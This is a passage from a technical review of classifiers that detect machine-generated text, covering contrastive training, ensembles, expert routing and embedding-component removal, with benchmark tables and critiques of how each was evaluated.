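DeTeCtive also held up well against attempts to disguise machine text. Its average recall on student essays was 99.1, and it fell only to 97.7 after the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote them. Under OUTFOX, an attack that shows a language model examples of essays that evade detection, its recall was 97.0, while a RoBERTa-base detector's fell from 93.0 to 81.5. The team credits the nearest-neighbour vote, which small changes in an embedding rarely overturn. This is plausible, but the test does not include a version that uses DeTeCtive's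 classifier instead.

### ConDA: learning from unlabelled text

*ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) is designed for developers who have plenty of text that includes a new generator's output but don't know which texts are human-written. It trains RoBERTa-base on two sets of news articles. The source set mixes human-written articles with one generator's output and is labelled. The target set mixes human-written articles with another generator's output and is unlabelled.

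The program makes a copy of every article with some words replaced by synonyms. It passes the originals and the copies through the same encoder and compresses each summary vector to 300 numbers. The loss has three parts:

- **Classification.** Cross-entropy on the source articles and their copies, the only part that uses labels.
- **Contrast.** Each article's only positive is its own copy, and every other text in the batch is a negative. This applies to source and target articles alike.
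- **Matching.** A penalty for the distance between the average source embedding and the average target embedding, after a mathematical transformation that makes the averages capture more of each distribution's shape. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

With *C* and *C*′ as the classification losses on the originals and copies, and *K*ₛ and *K*ₜ as the contrastive losses on source and target, the total is:

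*L* = (1 − *λ*₁)/2 · (*C* + *C*′) + *λ*₁/2 · (*K*ₛ + *K*ₜ) + *λ*₂ · MMD

The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the parts.

Unlike DeTeCtive's, the contrastive part uses no information about authorship, so it pushes two human-written articles apart just as it pushes a human-written article away from a machine-written one. It is meant to make embeddings insensitive to small changes in wording. The matching part is meant to make the boundary learned on the source data also work on the target data. This makes most sense when both sets have a similar share of human text, because otherwise matching the averages can pull human texts in one set towards machine texts in the other.

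The team tested all 30 combinations of source and target among six generators from TuringBench. Each row below averages over the five possible sources, and "source only" is RoBERTa fine-tuned on the source alone:

| Target | Source only, F1 | ConDA, F1 | ConDA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 57.2 | 84.6 | 0.944 |
| FAIR WMT19 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 0.812 |
| GPT-2 XL | 74.4 | 86.6 | 0.966 |
| GPT-3 | 64.8 | 83.2 | 0.968 |
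| GROVER | 37.6 | 73.4 | 0.946 |
| XLM | 81.0 | 90.2 | 0.931 |

ConDA had the higher F1 in 25 of the 30 combinations. Some of its remaining failures are threshold problems, like those of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 on ELI5. For example, with XLM as the source and GROVER as the target, its F1 was only 44 but its AUROC was 0.98.

The threshold probably also explains why ConDA had a higher F1 on GPT-3 text than a RoBERTa trained on labelled GPT-3 text, which scored only 72. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect noise in the GPT-3 data. But the supervised detector's AUROC was 0.988, higher than ConDA achieved with any source, so it ranked the texts better and probably had a badly placed threshold.

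According to the paper's abstract, ConDA comes within 0.8% of a fully supervised detector. This matches the AUROC gap when one picks the best source for each target, which requires labelled target text. Averaged over all sources, the gap is about 7 points (0.928 compared with 0.997).

ConDA did less well on ChatGPT. The team had gpt-3.5-turbo write news articles from Washington Post and CNN headlines, and used these and the original articles as the unlabelled target. AUROC ranged from 0.626 with XLM as the source to 0.877 with FAIR WMT19. With three of the six sources, ConDA did worse than OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which scored 0.715 without adaptation.

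### Paraphrase pairs and triplets

Roy Dipta and Shahriar (2024), in *HU at SemEval-2024 Task 8A*, entered a single Longformer with 149 million parameters in SemEval-2024's competition on machine-generated text. Most entries in such shared tasks combine several models. They ran all 3.6 million sentences of the training data through a paraphrasing model to give every text a machine-written paraphrase. Training should pull the embeddings of a text and its paraphrase together if the original was machine-written and push them apart if a person wrote it. The formula printed in the paper would push both kinds of pair apart, which is presumably a misprint.

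The system classified 89.07% of the test texts correctly and placed 21st of 137. The organizers' baseline, a plain RoBERTa-large with 355 million parameters, reached 88.47%. That 0.6-point difference is much smaller than the effect of changing the batch size. When Roy Dipta and Shahriar varied it after the competition, accuracy ranged from 73.52% to 93.86% with no clear pattern. The best of these runs would have placed eighth, but they identified it from test scores. They did not try the system without its contrastive loss, so the result doesn't show whether that loss helps.

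La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2024), in *Is Contrasting All You Need?*, used contrastive training both to detect machine text and to name the generator. Their system, WhosAI, trains BERT-base on triplets made of an anchor, a positive by the same author and a negative by a different one. With *d* as one minus cosine similarity, the loss for a triplet is:

*L* = max(*d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + *λ*, 0)

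The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin *λ*, which the team raised during training. For example, with a margin of 0.1, a triplet with the positive at a distance of 0.2 and the negative at 0.5 has no effect, so the program looks for triplets that still violate the margin. To classify a new text, WhosAI picks the author whose average embedding is nearest to the text's embedding. It needs to store only one vector per author, while DeTeCtive stores one per training text.

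WhosAI got an F1 of 0.999 at telling human from machine text on TuringBench, where plain RoBERTa also does almost perfectly. WhosAI scored 0.990 at naming the generator, which the team compares with 0.811 for the best RoBERTa on the benchmark's leaderboard. The comparison is unfair because the 0.990 comes from a version of the test with only one size of each model. With all 19 generators, WhosAI scored between 0.761 and 0.779, below RoBERTa. DeTeCtive scored 0.831 on the same benchmark.

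WhosAI's errors support DeTeCtive's assumption that models from one family write alike, which seems to hold at least among older generators. La Cava and colleagues found that different sizes of the same model, such as the four main sizes of GPT-2, had practically identical average embeddings.

### What the contrastive term adds

The best evidence would come from training the same encoder on the same data with and without the contrastive term. DeTeCtive's ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, come close to this but leave out the most important case. These are the average recall scores on MAGE:

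| Version of DeTeCtive | Human texts | Machine texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.36 | 96.94 | 96.15 |
| No cross-entropy | 93.03 | 96.99 | 95.01 |
| One human-or-machine contrast instead of four levels | 91.93 | 96.51 | 94.22 |
| Classifier instead of nearest neighbours | 88.99 | 97.39 | 93.19 |

Using four levels instead of one adds 1.9 points, and using nearest neighbours instead of the classifier adds 3.0. The paper reports no version trained with cross-entropy alone. The closest comparison is its plain RoBERTa, which scores 87.30, 5.9 points below DeTeCtive with its classifier. But that RoBERTa also started from different pretrained weights, and its training schedule may have been shorter.

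Part of DeTeCtive's lead may come from where it draws the boundary between human and machine text. The DeTeCtive paper reports average recall and F1 but not AUROC, so its results do not show how much better it separates the two classes. A plain RoBERTa-large that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on MAGE had an average recall of 89.2 but an AUROC of 0.982. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with that AUROC could reach an average recall of about 93 at the best threshold, which would remove about half of DeTeCtive's 7-point lead.

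All these ablations used held-out text from the same domains and generators as the training data, so none covers DeTeCtive's largest gain, which was on unseen domains.

The ConDA team did run the full detector without its contrastive loss, and on text from new generators. These are average AUROCs over the five sources for three targets:

| Version of ConDA | CTRL | FAIR WMT19 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
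| Complete | 0.944 | 0.812 | 0.966 |
| No contrastive loss | 0.898 | 0.687 | 0.959 |
| No matching penalty | 0.783 | 0.627 | 0.852 |

The contrastive loss improved results on all three targets, by 0.007 to 0.125. The matching penalty, which is not a contrastive method, improved them more in every case.

*Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) compares plain BERT with PECOLA, a contrastive detector from 2024, on text by Meta's OPT models, which neither detector saw in training. The training set always had 12,000 texts but drew on a varying number of generator families:

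| Families in training | BERT, accuracy | PECOLA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 81.1% |

PECOLA scored below BERT when trained on two generator families and 3 to 4 points above it when trained on more. This fits the idea that contrastive training learns what generators have in common by comparing many of them, but four pairs of scores are weak evidence. Going from two families to five raised BERT's accuracy by 5.3 points, more than switching to PECOLA did with any number of families.

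### Plain RoBERTa against FAID

*FAID* (Ta, Van and colleagues, 2025), a contrastive detector and successor to DeTeCtive, sorts texts into three classes: human-written, machine-written and collaborative. In collaborative texts, a language model has polished, continued or paraphrased a person's writing. The dataset contains 83,350 student thesis passages and paper abstracts in English and Vietnamese, with machine text from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families.

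FAID uses the same contrastive formula as DeTeCtive, with five levels of similarity. A text by one model family should be closest to other texts by that family, followed by texts by any model, collaborative texts involving the same family, collaborative texts involving any family, and human texts. The encoder, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with 279 million parameters, is also trained with cross-entropy. FAID classifies texts by fuzzy nearest neighbours, in which closer neighbours count for more and a text can belong partly to several classes. It can also add the embeddings of new texts to its database.

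When Ta and colleagues ran FAID without this stored database, using only the trained classifier, performance on unseen data dropped by 15% to 30%. Their ablations cover the database, the neighbour search method and the encoder, but not the contrastive loss.

Their tests of transfer used 150 essays written for IELTS, an English proficiency exam, along with machine and collaborative versions, and text from three new model families: Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. One of their baselines was a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base that read only the first 256 tokens of each text. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on FAID's data with the usual 512 tokens and three passes, and got quite different results. The figures are accuracy over the three classes:

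| Test texts | FAID | RoBERTa, run by Ta and colleagues | RoBERTa, run by Shen and colleagues | Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa with extra tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains and generators | 95.6 | 94.3 | 93.7 | – |
| Unseen domain | 62.8 | 52.8 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Unseen generators | 93.3 | 75.7 | 92.7 | – |
| Both unseen | 66.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 88.2 |

FAID beats RoBERTa by 10 points on the unseen domain in its own paper, but it loses to the newer RoBERTa by 10 points. That loss is much larger than the standard deviation of the newer RoBERTa's score across three runs (0.8). On unseen generators, the 0.6-point difference between the two is smaller than RoBERTa's variation between runs (1.5). FAID is clearly ahead only on familiar text.

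For a plain detector, extra tuning serves the same purpose as adding texts to a database. Shen and colleagues continued training on the small labelled validation sets supplied with two of the tests, and accuracy on the essays rose from 72.7% to 91.5%, though the essays were then no longer an unseen domain. The gain could also be partly spurious if versions of the same essay appear in both the validation and test sets, which is a real possibility with only 150 original essays.

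Shen and colleagues trained only on the English part of the data, while FAID also trained on Vietnamese. FAID's accuracy on English is 96.4%, so its lead on familiar text is 2.7 points rather than 1.9. The Vietnamese data may have hurt FAID on the English essays, and FAID also has a larger encoder, so the comparison does not show that contrastive training makes transfer worse. But it removes the main evidence that FAID's method improves transfer, because a RoBERTa with less than half as many parameters and no contrastive loss or database did at least as well on the essays.

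## Ensembles of transformer classifiers

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors into one decision, so that the others can outvote a detector that makes a mistake. This works only if the detectors make different mistakes. In studies from 2023 and 2024, ensembles of BERT-family classifiers beat their best member by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points on text similar to their training data. The only one of these studies that also tested on unfamiliar text found a larger gain there, but accuracy stayed below 75%.

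### Ways to combine scores

Suppose three detectors estimate the probability that a machine wrote a text at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40. In a majority vote, also called hard voting, each detector votes using a threshold of 0.5, and the ensemble labels the text human by two votes to one. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.60, so the ensemble labels the text machine-written. Averaging takes confidence into account, which helps only if the detectors are fairly well calibrated, because an overconfident detector can dominate the average even when it is wrong.

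A weighted average lets some detectors count for more than others. Developers usually fit the weights to labelled texts with a logistic regression. For detectors with scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, it computes:

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃)))

The constant *b* shifts the decision threshold, so fitting the weights can correct a badly placed threshold and raise accuracy even if the detectors add no information to each other.

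Stacking generalizes this idea by training a second model on the outputs of the first ones. The simplest second model is a logistic regression. A small neural network or a set of decision trees can also learn rules, such as relying on one detector only when another gives an uncertain score. The second model should be trained on texts that the first models were not trained on, because detectors are nearly always right about their own training texts, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

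### What a vote can gain

Take three detectors that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The vote is right 97.2% of the time, which removes almost three quarters of the errors. If the detectors all fail on the same texts, the vote is right 90% of the time and gains nothing. Other patterns of error give other results:

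| How the errors fall | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| Independently | 97.2% |
| Half of each detector's errors on texts that all three get wrong, the rest independently | 94.2% |
| All on the same texts | 90% |
| Always on exactly two detectors at once | 85% |

In the last case a vote does worse than a single detector, because every error already has a majority behind it.

Detectors based on BERT-family encoders are unlikely to make independent errors. They usually train on the same labelled texts, so they can learn the same accidental cues, and some texts are too short to contain enough evidence for any detector.

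### Five encoders on familiar and unfamiliar text

Lai, Zhang and Chen (2024) combined five encoders in *Adaptive Ensembles of Fine-Tuned Transformers for LLM-Generated Text Detection*. Three have not appeared earlier in this report: ALBERT, which reuses the same weights across its layers; FNet, which replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens; and XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in about a hundred languages. Despite the words "Fine-Tuned" in the title, the team froze all five encoders and trained only the heads.

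The training data were 35,364 texts from a dataset called DAIGT, about two thirds of them human-written. The in-domain test used 8,842 other DAIGT texts. For unfamiliar text, the team used 1,562 texts from Deepfake, the benchmark also known as MAGE. The ensembles were a majority vote and three stacked models, which Lai and colleagues call adaptive:

| Detector | Accuracy, DAIGT | Accuracy, Deepfake |
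|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 90.6% | 56.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| FNet | 87.0% | 65.9% |
| ALBERT | 92.3% | 69.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.7% | 60.2% |
| Majority vote | 97.0% | 65.1% |
| Stacked, neural network | 99.2% | 73.6% |
| Stacked, random forest | 99.2% | 72.2% |
| Stacked, boosted trees | 99.2% | 71.8% |

The abstract reports that stacking raised accuracy from 91.8% to 99.2% on DAIGT and from 62.9% to 72.5% on Deepfake. The lower figures are averages of the five single detectors. Stacking beat the best single detector by 1.8 points on DAIGT and by between 1.9 and 3.7 points on Deepfake.

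The smaller gain on Deepfake slightly understates the ensemble's benefit, because nobody could have known in advance that ALBERT would transfer best. A developer who chose by DAIGT scores would have picked DeBERTa-v3, which got 61.6% on Deepfake, at least 10 points below every stacked model. An ensemble can protect against choosing the wrong encoder. Still, 73.6% is poor on a test set where labelling everything human would score 51%.

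The majority vote was less accurate than DeBERTa-v3 on DAIGT and less accurate than both ALBERT and FNet on Deepfake. It could not correct for differences in how readily the detectors flagged text as machine-written. On DAIGT, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 13.7% of human texts and missed 0.6% of machine texts, while FNet wrongly flagged 3.9% and missed 31.5%. A stacked model can learn to correct for these differences, so some of its gain may come from better thresholds rather than from combining different evidence. A new threshold for DeBERTa-v3 alone might have recovered part of that gain. Lai and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would separate the two effects.

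The paper does not explicitly state which texts trained the stacked models, but the only training data it lists is DAIGT's training portion. If so, the stacked models' weights were fitted to the distribution of the DAIGT test set and not to that of Deepfake, so the gain on Deepfake reflects transfer. On DAIGT, stacking with the neural network cut the false positive rate from DeBERTa-v3's 3.3% to 0.4%. The paper reports only accuracy for Deepfake, so the false positive rate on unfamiliar text is unknown.

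### The ALTA 2023 shared task

In the 2023 edition of the Australasian Language Technology Association's (ALTA) annual competition, teams had to tell human text from machine text. *Overview of the 2023 ALTA Shared Task* (Molla, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes the data. The human texts came from a German–English translation benchmark, news summaries, WikiData and OpenWebText. The machine texts came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which translated, summarized or paraphrased text. Teams received 18,000 labelled texts for training, and the development and test sets had 2,000 texts each. All three sets were half human and half machine.

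Eight teams entered the final test. The organizers' baseline was a single RoBERTa-large:

| Team | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OD-21 | Falcon-7B, with extra prompting for uncertain texts | 99.10% |
| DetectorBuilder | Majority vote of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 | 98.45% |
| AAST-NLP | Majority vote of DistilBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa | 98.35% |
| SamNLP | DeBERTa-v3 and XLM-RoBERTa joined and trained together | 98.20% |
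| Baseline | RoBERTa-large | 97.65% |
| VDetect | Various ensembles of transformers and other classifiers | 97.15% |
| cantnlp | Not given | 96.75% |
| ScaLER | Not given | 96.65% |
| SynthDetectives | Stack of ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and XLNet | 95.55% |

The winner used one much larger language model instead of an ensemble, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant. Three ensembles beat the baseline and two scored below it.

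The texts averaged about 35 words, and length alone identified some of the machine-written ones. In the training data, human texts had 10 to 96 words and machine texts had 1 to 192, so any text outside the human range was machine-written. The organizers also drew the three sets at random from the same pool, so all the ALTA scores are in-domain and don't show how well the classifiers would do on unfamiliar text.

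The AAST-NLP team gives the clearest measure of what a vote adds. El-Sayed and Nasr (2023), in *An Ensemble Based Approach To Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base several times with different learning rates and batch sizes. The versions had the same development accuracy but disagreed on some texts, which suggested a vote. On the test set they report:

| System | Accuracy | Errors in 2,000 texts |
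|---|---|---|
| One RoBERTa-base | 98.25% | 35 |
| Vote of DistilBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa-base | 98.35% | 33 |
| Vote of three RoBERTa-base models | 98.35% | 33 |
| Vote of three RoBERTa-large models (unofficial) | 98.6% | 28 |

If three RoBERTa-base models had each made 35 errors independently, their vote would have made about two errors. It made 33, so the models must have misclassified nearly the same texts. The difference of two errors between the vote and a single model is also well within chance.

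Training a single model well mattered more than ensemble voting. El-Sayed and Nasr's single RoBERTa-base beat the organizers' much larger RoBERTa-large by 0.6 points. They trained for ten epochs and tried several learning rates, which may explain the difference.

### Stacking frozen encoders

In *Stacking the Odds*, the SynthDetectives team (Nguyen, Naing and Joshi, 2023) combined four encoders: ALBERT, a small ELECTRA, RoBERTa-base and XLNet, a relative of BERT that learned to predict words in shuffled order. They passed every text through the pretrained encoders once and saved the summary vectors. They then trained one small layer per encoder and a logistic regression on the four outputs.

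On a tenth of the labelled data that they had held out, the scores were:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.11% |
| XLNet | 93.61% |
| ALBERT | 95.67% |
| RoBERTa | 95.72% |
| Stack | 96.94% |

The stack beat RoBERTa by 1.2 points, or 22 of 1,800 texts. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the logistic regression on the four classifiers' predictions for their own training texts, which risks the overconfidence described above. Those texts came from the same distribution as the test texts, which otherwise favoured the stack. Its accuracy nevertheless fell to 95.55% on the official test. The paper gives no official test score for any single classifier, so it is unclear whether the stack kept its advantage.

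Freezing the encoders probably hurt the stack more. CheckGPT's developers found that a frozen RoBERTa does poorly when the classifier sees only the first token's vector. On the official test, the stack of four frozen encoders made 89 errors, while one fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base made 35.

### Transformers with convolutional networks

The VDetect team also combined different kinds of networks. In *An Ensemble Method Based on the Combination of Transformers*, Liyanage and Buscaldi (2023) describe systems that pass an encoder's token vectors into a three-layer convolutional network. These are ensembles only in a loose sense, because the two parts form one model that makes one decision. Liyanage and Buscaldi also joined the outputs of pairs of encoders, such as BERT and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers.

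They trained on 80% of ALTA's labelled data and tested on the other 20%, averaging five runs:

| Encoder | Alone, F1 | With convolutional network, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.81 | 97.42 |
| SciBERT | 94.89 | 97.56 |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.67 | 98.36 |

The abstract gives 98.36 as SciBERT's score, but the results table and the text give it as DeBERTa's. Combining BERT-base with SciBERT scored 97.80, slightly higher than combining either one with a convolutional network.

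The encoders alone received raw text, while the combined models received lower-case text without punctuation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the convolutional network. If the network does help, a plausible reason is that it uses every token's vector, as CheckGPT's head does.

The scores come from the team's own split. VDetect reached 97.15% in the official test, half a point below the single RoBERTa-large. The paper does not identify which of its systems produced that result.

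Liyanage and Buscaldi also combined three simpler classifiers based on word counts. The best of the three, naive Bayes, scored 89.04 alone. Combining them by voting raised the score to 90.29, but stacking lowered it to 88.23.

### The cost of extra passes

Combining the scores takes almost no computation. Lai and colleagues trained their neural-network combiner in about five seconds. Most of the computation goes into running the texts through every encoder, which must be done again for each new text.

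The five encoders in Lai and colleagues' ensemble need about four times as many multiplications per text as one BERT-base. A vote of three RoBERTa-base models needs three times as many as one, and made two fewer errors on the ALTA test. El-Sayed and Nasr's vote of three RoBERTa-large models needs more than ten times as many as one RoBERTa-base, and made seven fewer errors. At CheckGPT's speed, that vote would take about half an hour to check a university's 20,000 essays, but the extra computation matters more for a platform that checks millions of texts a day.

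An ensemble of classifiers on top of a single shared encoder takes much less computation than running several encoders, but its classifiers all receive the same vectors, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Routing texts to experts

A router is a classifier that selects which detectors to run on a given text or how much weight to give each one. In this design, called a mixture of experts, each detector can specialize. Results from 2025 are mixed.

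Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Detectors*, put six expert heads on one encoder. In the "hard" version the router picks one head per text, and in the "soft" version it takes a weighted average of all six. The task was to say whether a human, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote a text. These are the accuracies on in-domain text:

| Encoder | Plain fine-tuning | Hard routing | Soft routing |
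|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.61% | 89.97% | 89.57% |
| DistilBERT | 92.55% | 88.42% | 89.83% |
| RoBERTa | 91.81% | 89.05% | 89.13% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 92.66% | 87.66% | 91.22% |
| ModernBERT | 94.57% | – | – |

Routing lowered accuracy for every encoder. The best routed model scored 3.4 points below ModernBERT, a newer encoder fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and slightly below boosted trees on weighted word counts, which scored 91.56%. Adding experts lowered accuracy further. Hard routing on BERT scored 92.61% with one expert, 91.04% with three and 89.97% with six.

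Routing among fully separate detectors did better. In *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025) built DoGEN from Qwen1.5-1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter language model rather than a BERT-family encoder. They fine-tuned one copy as a detector for each of MAGE's ten training domains and another as a router that classifies texts by domain. For each text, the router selects the detectors for the two most likely domains and weights their scores by its confidence in each.

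They compared DoGEN with fixed combinations of the same ten experts and with single models trained on all ten domains. The MAGE figures below are averages of the AUROC for each domain. RAID is a separate benchmark with eight domains, several of which resemble MAGE's:

| System | MAGE, 10 familiar domains | MAGE, 4 unseen domains | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.8-billion-parameter model | 0.987 | 0.710 | 0.933 |
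| Ten experts, equal weights | 0.972 | 0.655 | 0.927 |
| Ten experts, fitted fixed weights | 0.980 | 0.668 | 0.920 |
| DoGEN | 0.990 | 0.722 | 0.958 |
| One 32-billion-parameter model | 0.956 | 0.922 | 0.947 |

DoGEN outperformed the large single model on familiar domains and on RAID, but scored 0.2 lower on MAGE's unseen domains. Tripathi and colleagues argue that the unseen-domain tests are flawed because they count human text paraphrased by GPT-3.5 as machine-written, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored much higher with the same labels. Fixed combinations of the experts did worse than one small model on all three tests, whether the weights were equal or fitted on MAGE.

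DoGEN uses 5.4 billion parameters per text, about 43 times as many as RoBERTa-base. Training the ten experts took 235 GPU-hours, compared with 9 for the small single model and 405 for the large one.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, found that experts can help a BERT-family detector on unfamiliar text. They trained a shared RoBERTa-base on five MAGE domains, with some small expert networks for each domain and others for all of them. A router then learned by trial and error which domain's experts gave the correct label with most confidence. Average F1 on five other MAGE domains was:

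| Version | F1 on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base without experts | 79.9 |
| Shared experts only | 83.5 |
| Domain experts only | 83.8 |
| All experts, random domain assigned to each text | 84.2 |
| Complete system | 85.7 |

The complete system gained 5.8 points over plain RoBERTa, but three quarters of that gain remained when the system chose the domain at random. The extra networks therefore helped more than the routing. The system took 27.4 milliseconds per text, about twice as long as another RoBERTa-base detector in the same test.

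The gain may also be somewhat overstated, because Ma and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of experts, and how many domains' experts to consult, by comparing F1 on the same five unseen domains they used for the final test.

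## Removing parts of the embedding

In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) removed some components of the embedding before classification. They argue that these components mostly carry topic and style, which help a classifier on text that resembles its training data but make it less accurate on other text, so a classifier without them should transfer better. Removing them did improve transfer on average, but most gains were a few points. The larger gains either depended on labelled text from the same domains as the test or came from a small sample.

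### How a coordinate can mislead a classifier

The detector is a logistic regression on top of a frozen encoder, usually RoBERTa-base. Its input is the average of the encoder's token vectors, a list of 768 numbers called coordinates. Training adjusts only a weight for each coordinate and a constant, 769 numbers in total.

Suppose one coordinate rises with sentence length, and the machine-written Wikipedia articles in the training data have longer sentences than the human ones. The logistic regression will give that coordinate a large positive weight. If people on Reddit write longer sentences than the chatbot does, the same weight makes their posts more likely to be classified as machine-written. Setting the coordinate to zero before training forces the classifier to use the other 767. This may lower accuracy only slightly on Wikipedia, where other coordinates carry overlapping evidence,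 and raise it considerably on Reddit.

The purpose is better transfer, not speed, because each text still has to pass through the encoder.

### Choosing coordinates by greedy search

The simplest of the three methods finds harmful coordinates by trial and error, using labelled texts from two domains. Kuznetsov and colleagues used Wikipedia and Reddit. The method trains 768 classifiers on the Wikipedia texts, each missing a different coordinate, and tests them on Reddit. It drops the coordinate whose absence gives the best Reddit accuracy, then repeats the process with the remaining 767 until one is left. It then removes the coordinates that had been dropped when Reddit accuracy peaked.

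The program then runs the same search from Reddit to Wikipedia. The final detector omits only the coordinates that both searches removed.

Each search trains about 295,000 classifiers, which is feasible only because they are small and reuse saved embeddings. The program never restores a dropped coordinate, so it may miss the best combination. Text cleaning also affects the outcome, and the search went noticeably differently when the team deleted every character except English letters, digits and four punctuation marks.

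### Switching off attention heads

In each of its 12 layers, RoBERTa-base has 12 attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted mixture of the token vectors. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is approximately a sum:

embedding ≈ initial token vectors + outputs of the feed-forward blocks + outputs of the 144 attention heads

The feed-forward blocks transform each token separately. Each term in the sum has a scaling factor that depends on the text. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes that head's term.

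The deletion does not remove all of the head's influence, because later layers also take the head's output as input. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite earlier work that found this indirect effect small enough to ignore. That work studied CLIP, a model that processes images, and the effect is less obviously small for the first layer of RoBERTa, which feeds eleven others.

The team tried switching off all 12 heads in one layer at a time. They also tried switching off a set of heads picked by accuracy on separate validation texts.

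### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The third method removes a direction instead of a coordinate or a head, because a property such as sentence length may be spread over many coordinates. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to remove such a property from embeddings while changing them as little as possible. The method needs texts labelled for the property, for example "long sentences" and "short sentences".

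The method gives every class the same average embedding. A linear classifier scores a text by a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates, so its average score for a class equals its score for the class's average embedding. Every class therefore gets the same average score, and variation around that average can only increase the expected cross-entropy loss. As a result, no linear classifier can do better than giving every text the same score.

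For an embedding *x*, the formula is:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average embedding. The matrix *W* "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from the original embedding removes that part.

With two classes there is at most one direction to remove, and the formula simplifies. If *δ* is the difference between the two class averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, then:

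*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*]

Take embeddings with only two coordinates. Half the texts have long sentences and average (1, 0), and half have short ones and average (−1, 0), so *μ* is (0, 0) and *δ* is (2, 0). Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 3, the second a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The fraction in the formula then works out as (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2, and the result is:

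*r*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*x*₂, *x*₂)

LEACE moves a text at (4, 1) to (1, 1) and both class averages to (0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalize the averages, but it would move the text to (0, 1) and change the embeddings more, by an average squared distance of 3 instead of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, because that part is unrelated to sentence length.

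In a test on BERT embeddings of short biographies, LEACE made linear classifiers no better than guessing at identifying the subject's gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In one experiment in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier still identified the erased property 84.5% of the time, down from 88.0% before erasure, with chance at 50%. The guarantee also doesn't cover every measure of performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the group averages are equal.

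The first limit matters little for Kuznetsov and colleagues, because their detector is linear. A bigger concern is that they fitted LEACE on other texts, an existing collection of sentences labelled for ten properties: sentence length, the depth of the syntax tree, the sentence's top-level structure, which of 1,000 words it contains, its tense, the grammatical number of its subject and of its object, and three kinds of deliberate error. Equal averages on these sentences do not guarantee equal averages on the longer passages that the detector classifies.

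### Transfer with RoBERTa

The team tested all three methods on two datasets. One came from the SemEval-2024 competition and covers five domains and five generators, and the classifier trained on one domain or one generator at a time. The other, GPT-3D, has texts from Wikipedia, Reddit and StackExchange, with machine versions by OpenAI's davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The scores are balanced accuracy, the same measure as DeTeCtive's average recall, so chance is 50:

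| Removed from RoBERTa | SemEval, new domain | SemEval, new generator | GPT-3D, new domain | GPT-3D, new generator | GPT-3D, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| All heads in layer 1 | 76.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| All heads in layer 4 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Chosen heads | 74.3 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Chosen coordinates | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
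| Top-level structure (LEACE) | 75.1 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| Tree depth (LEACE) | 73.9 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 |

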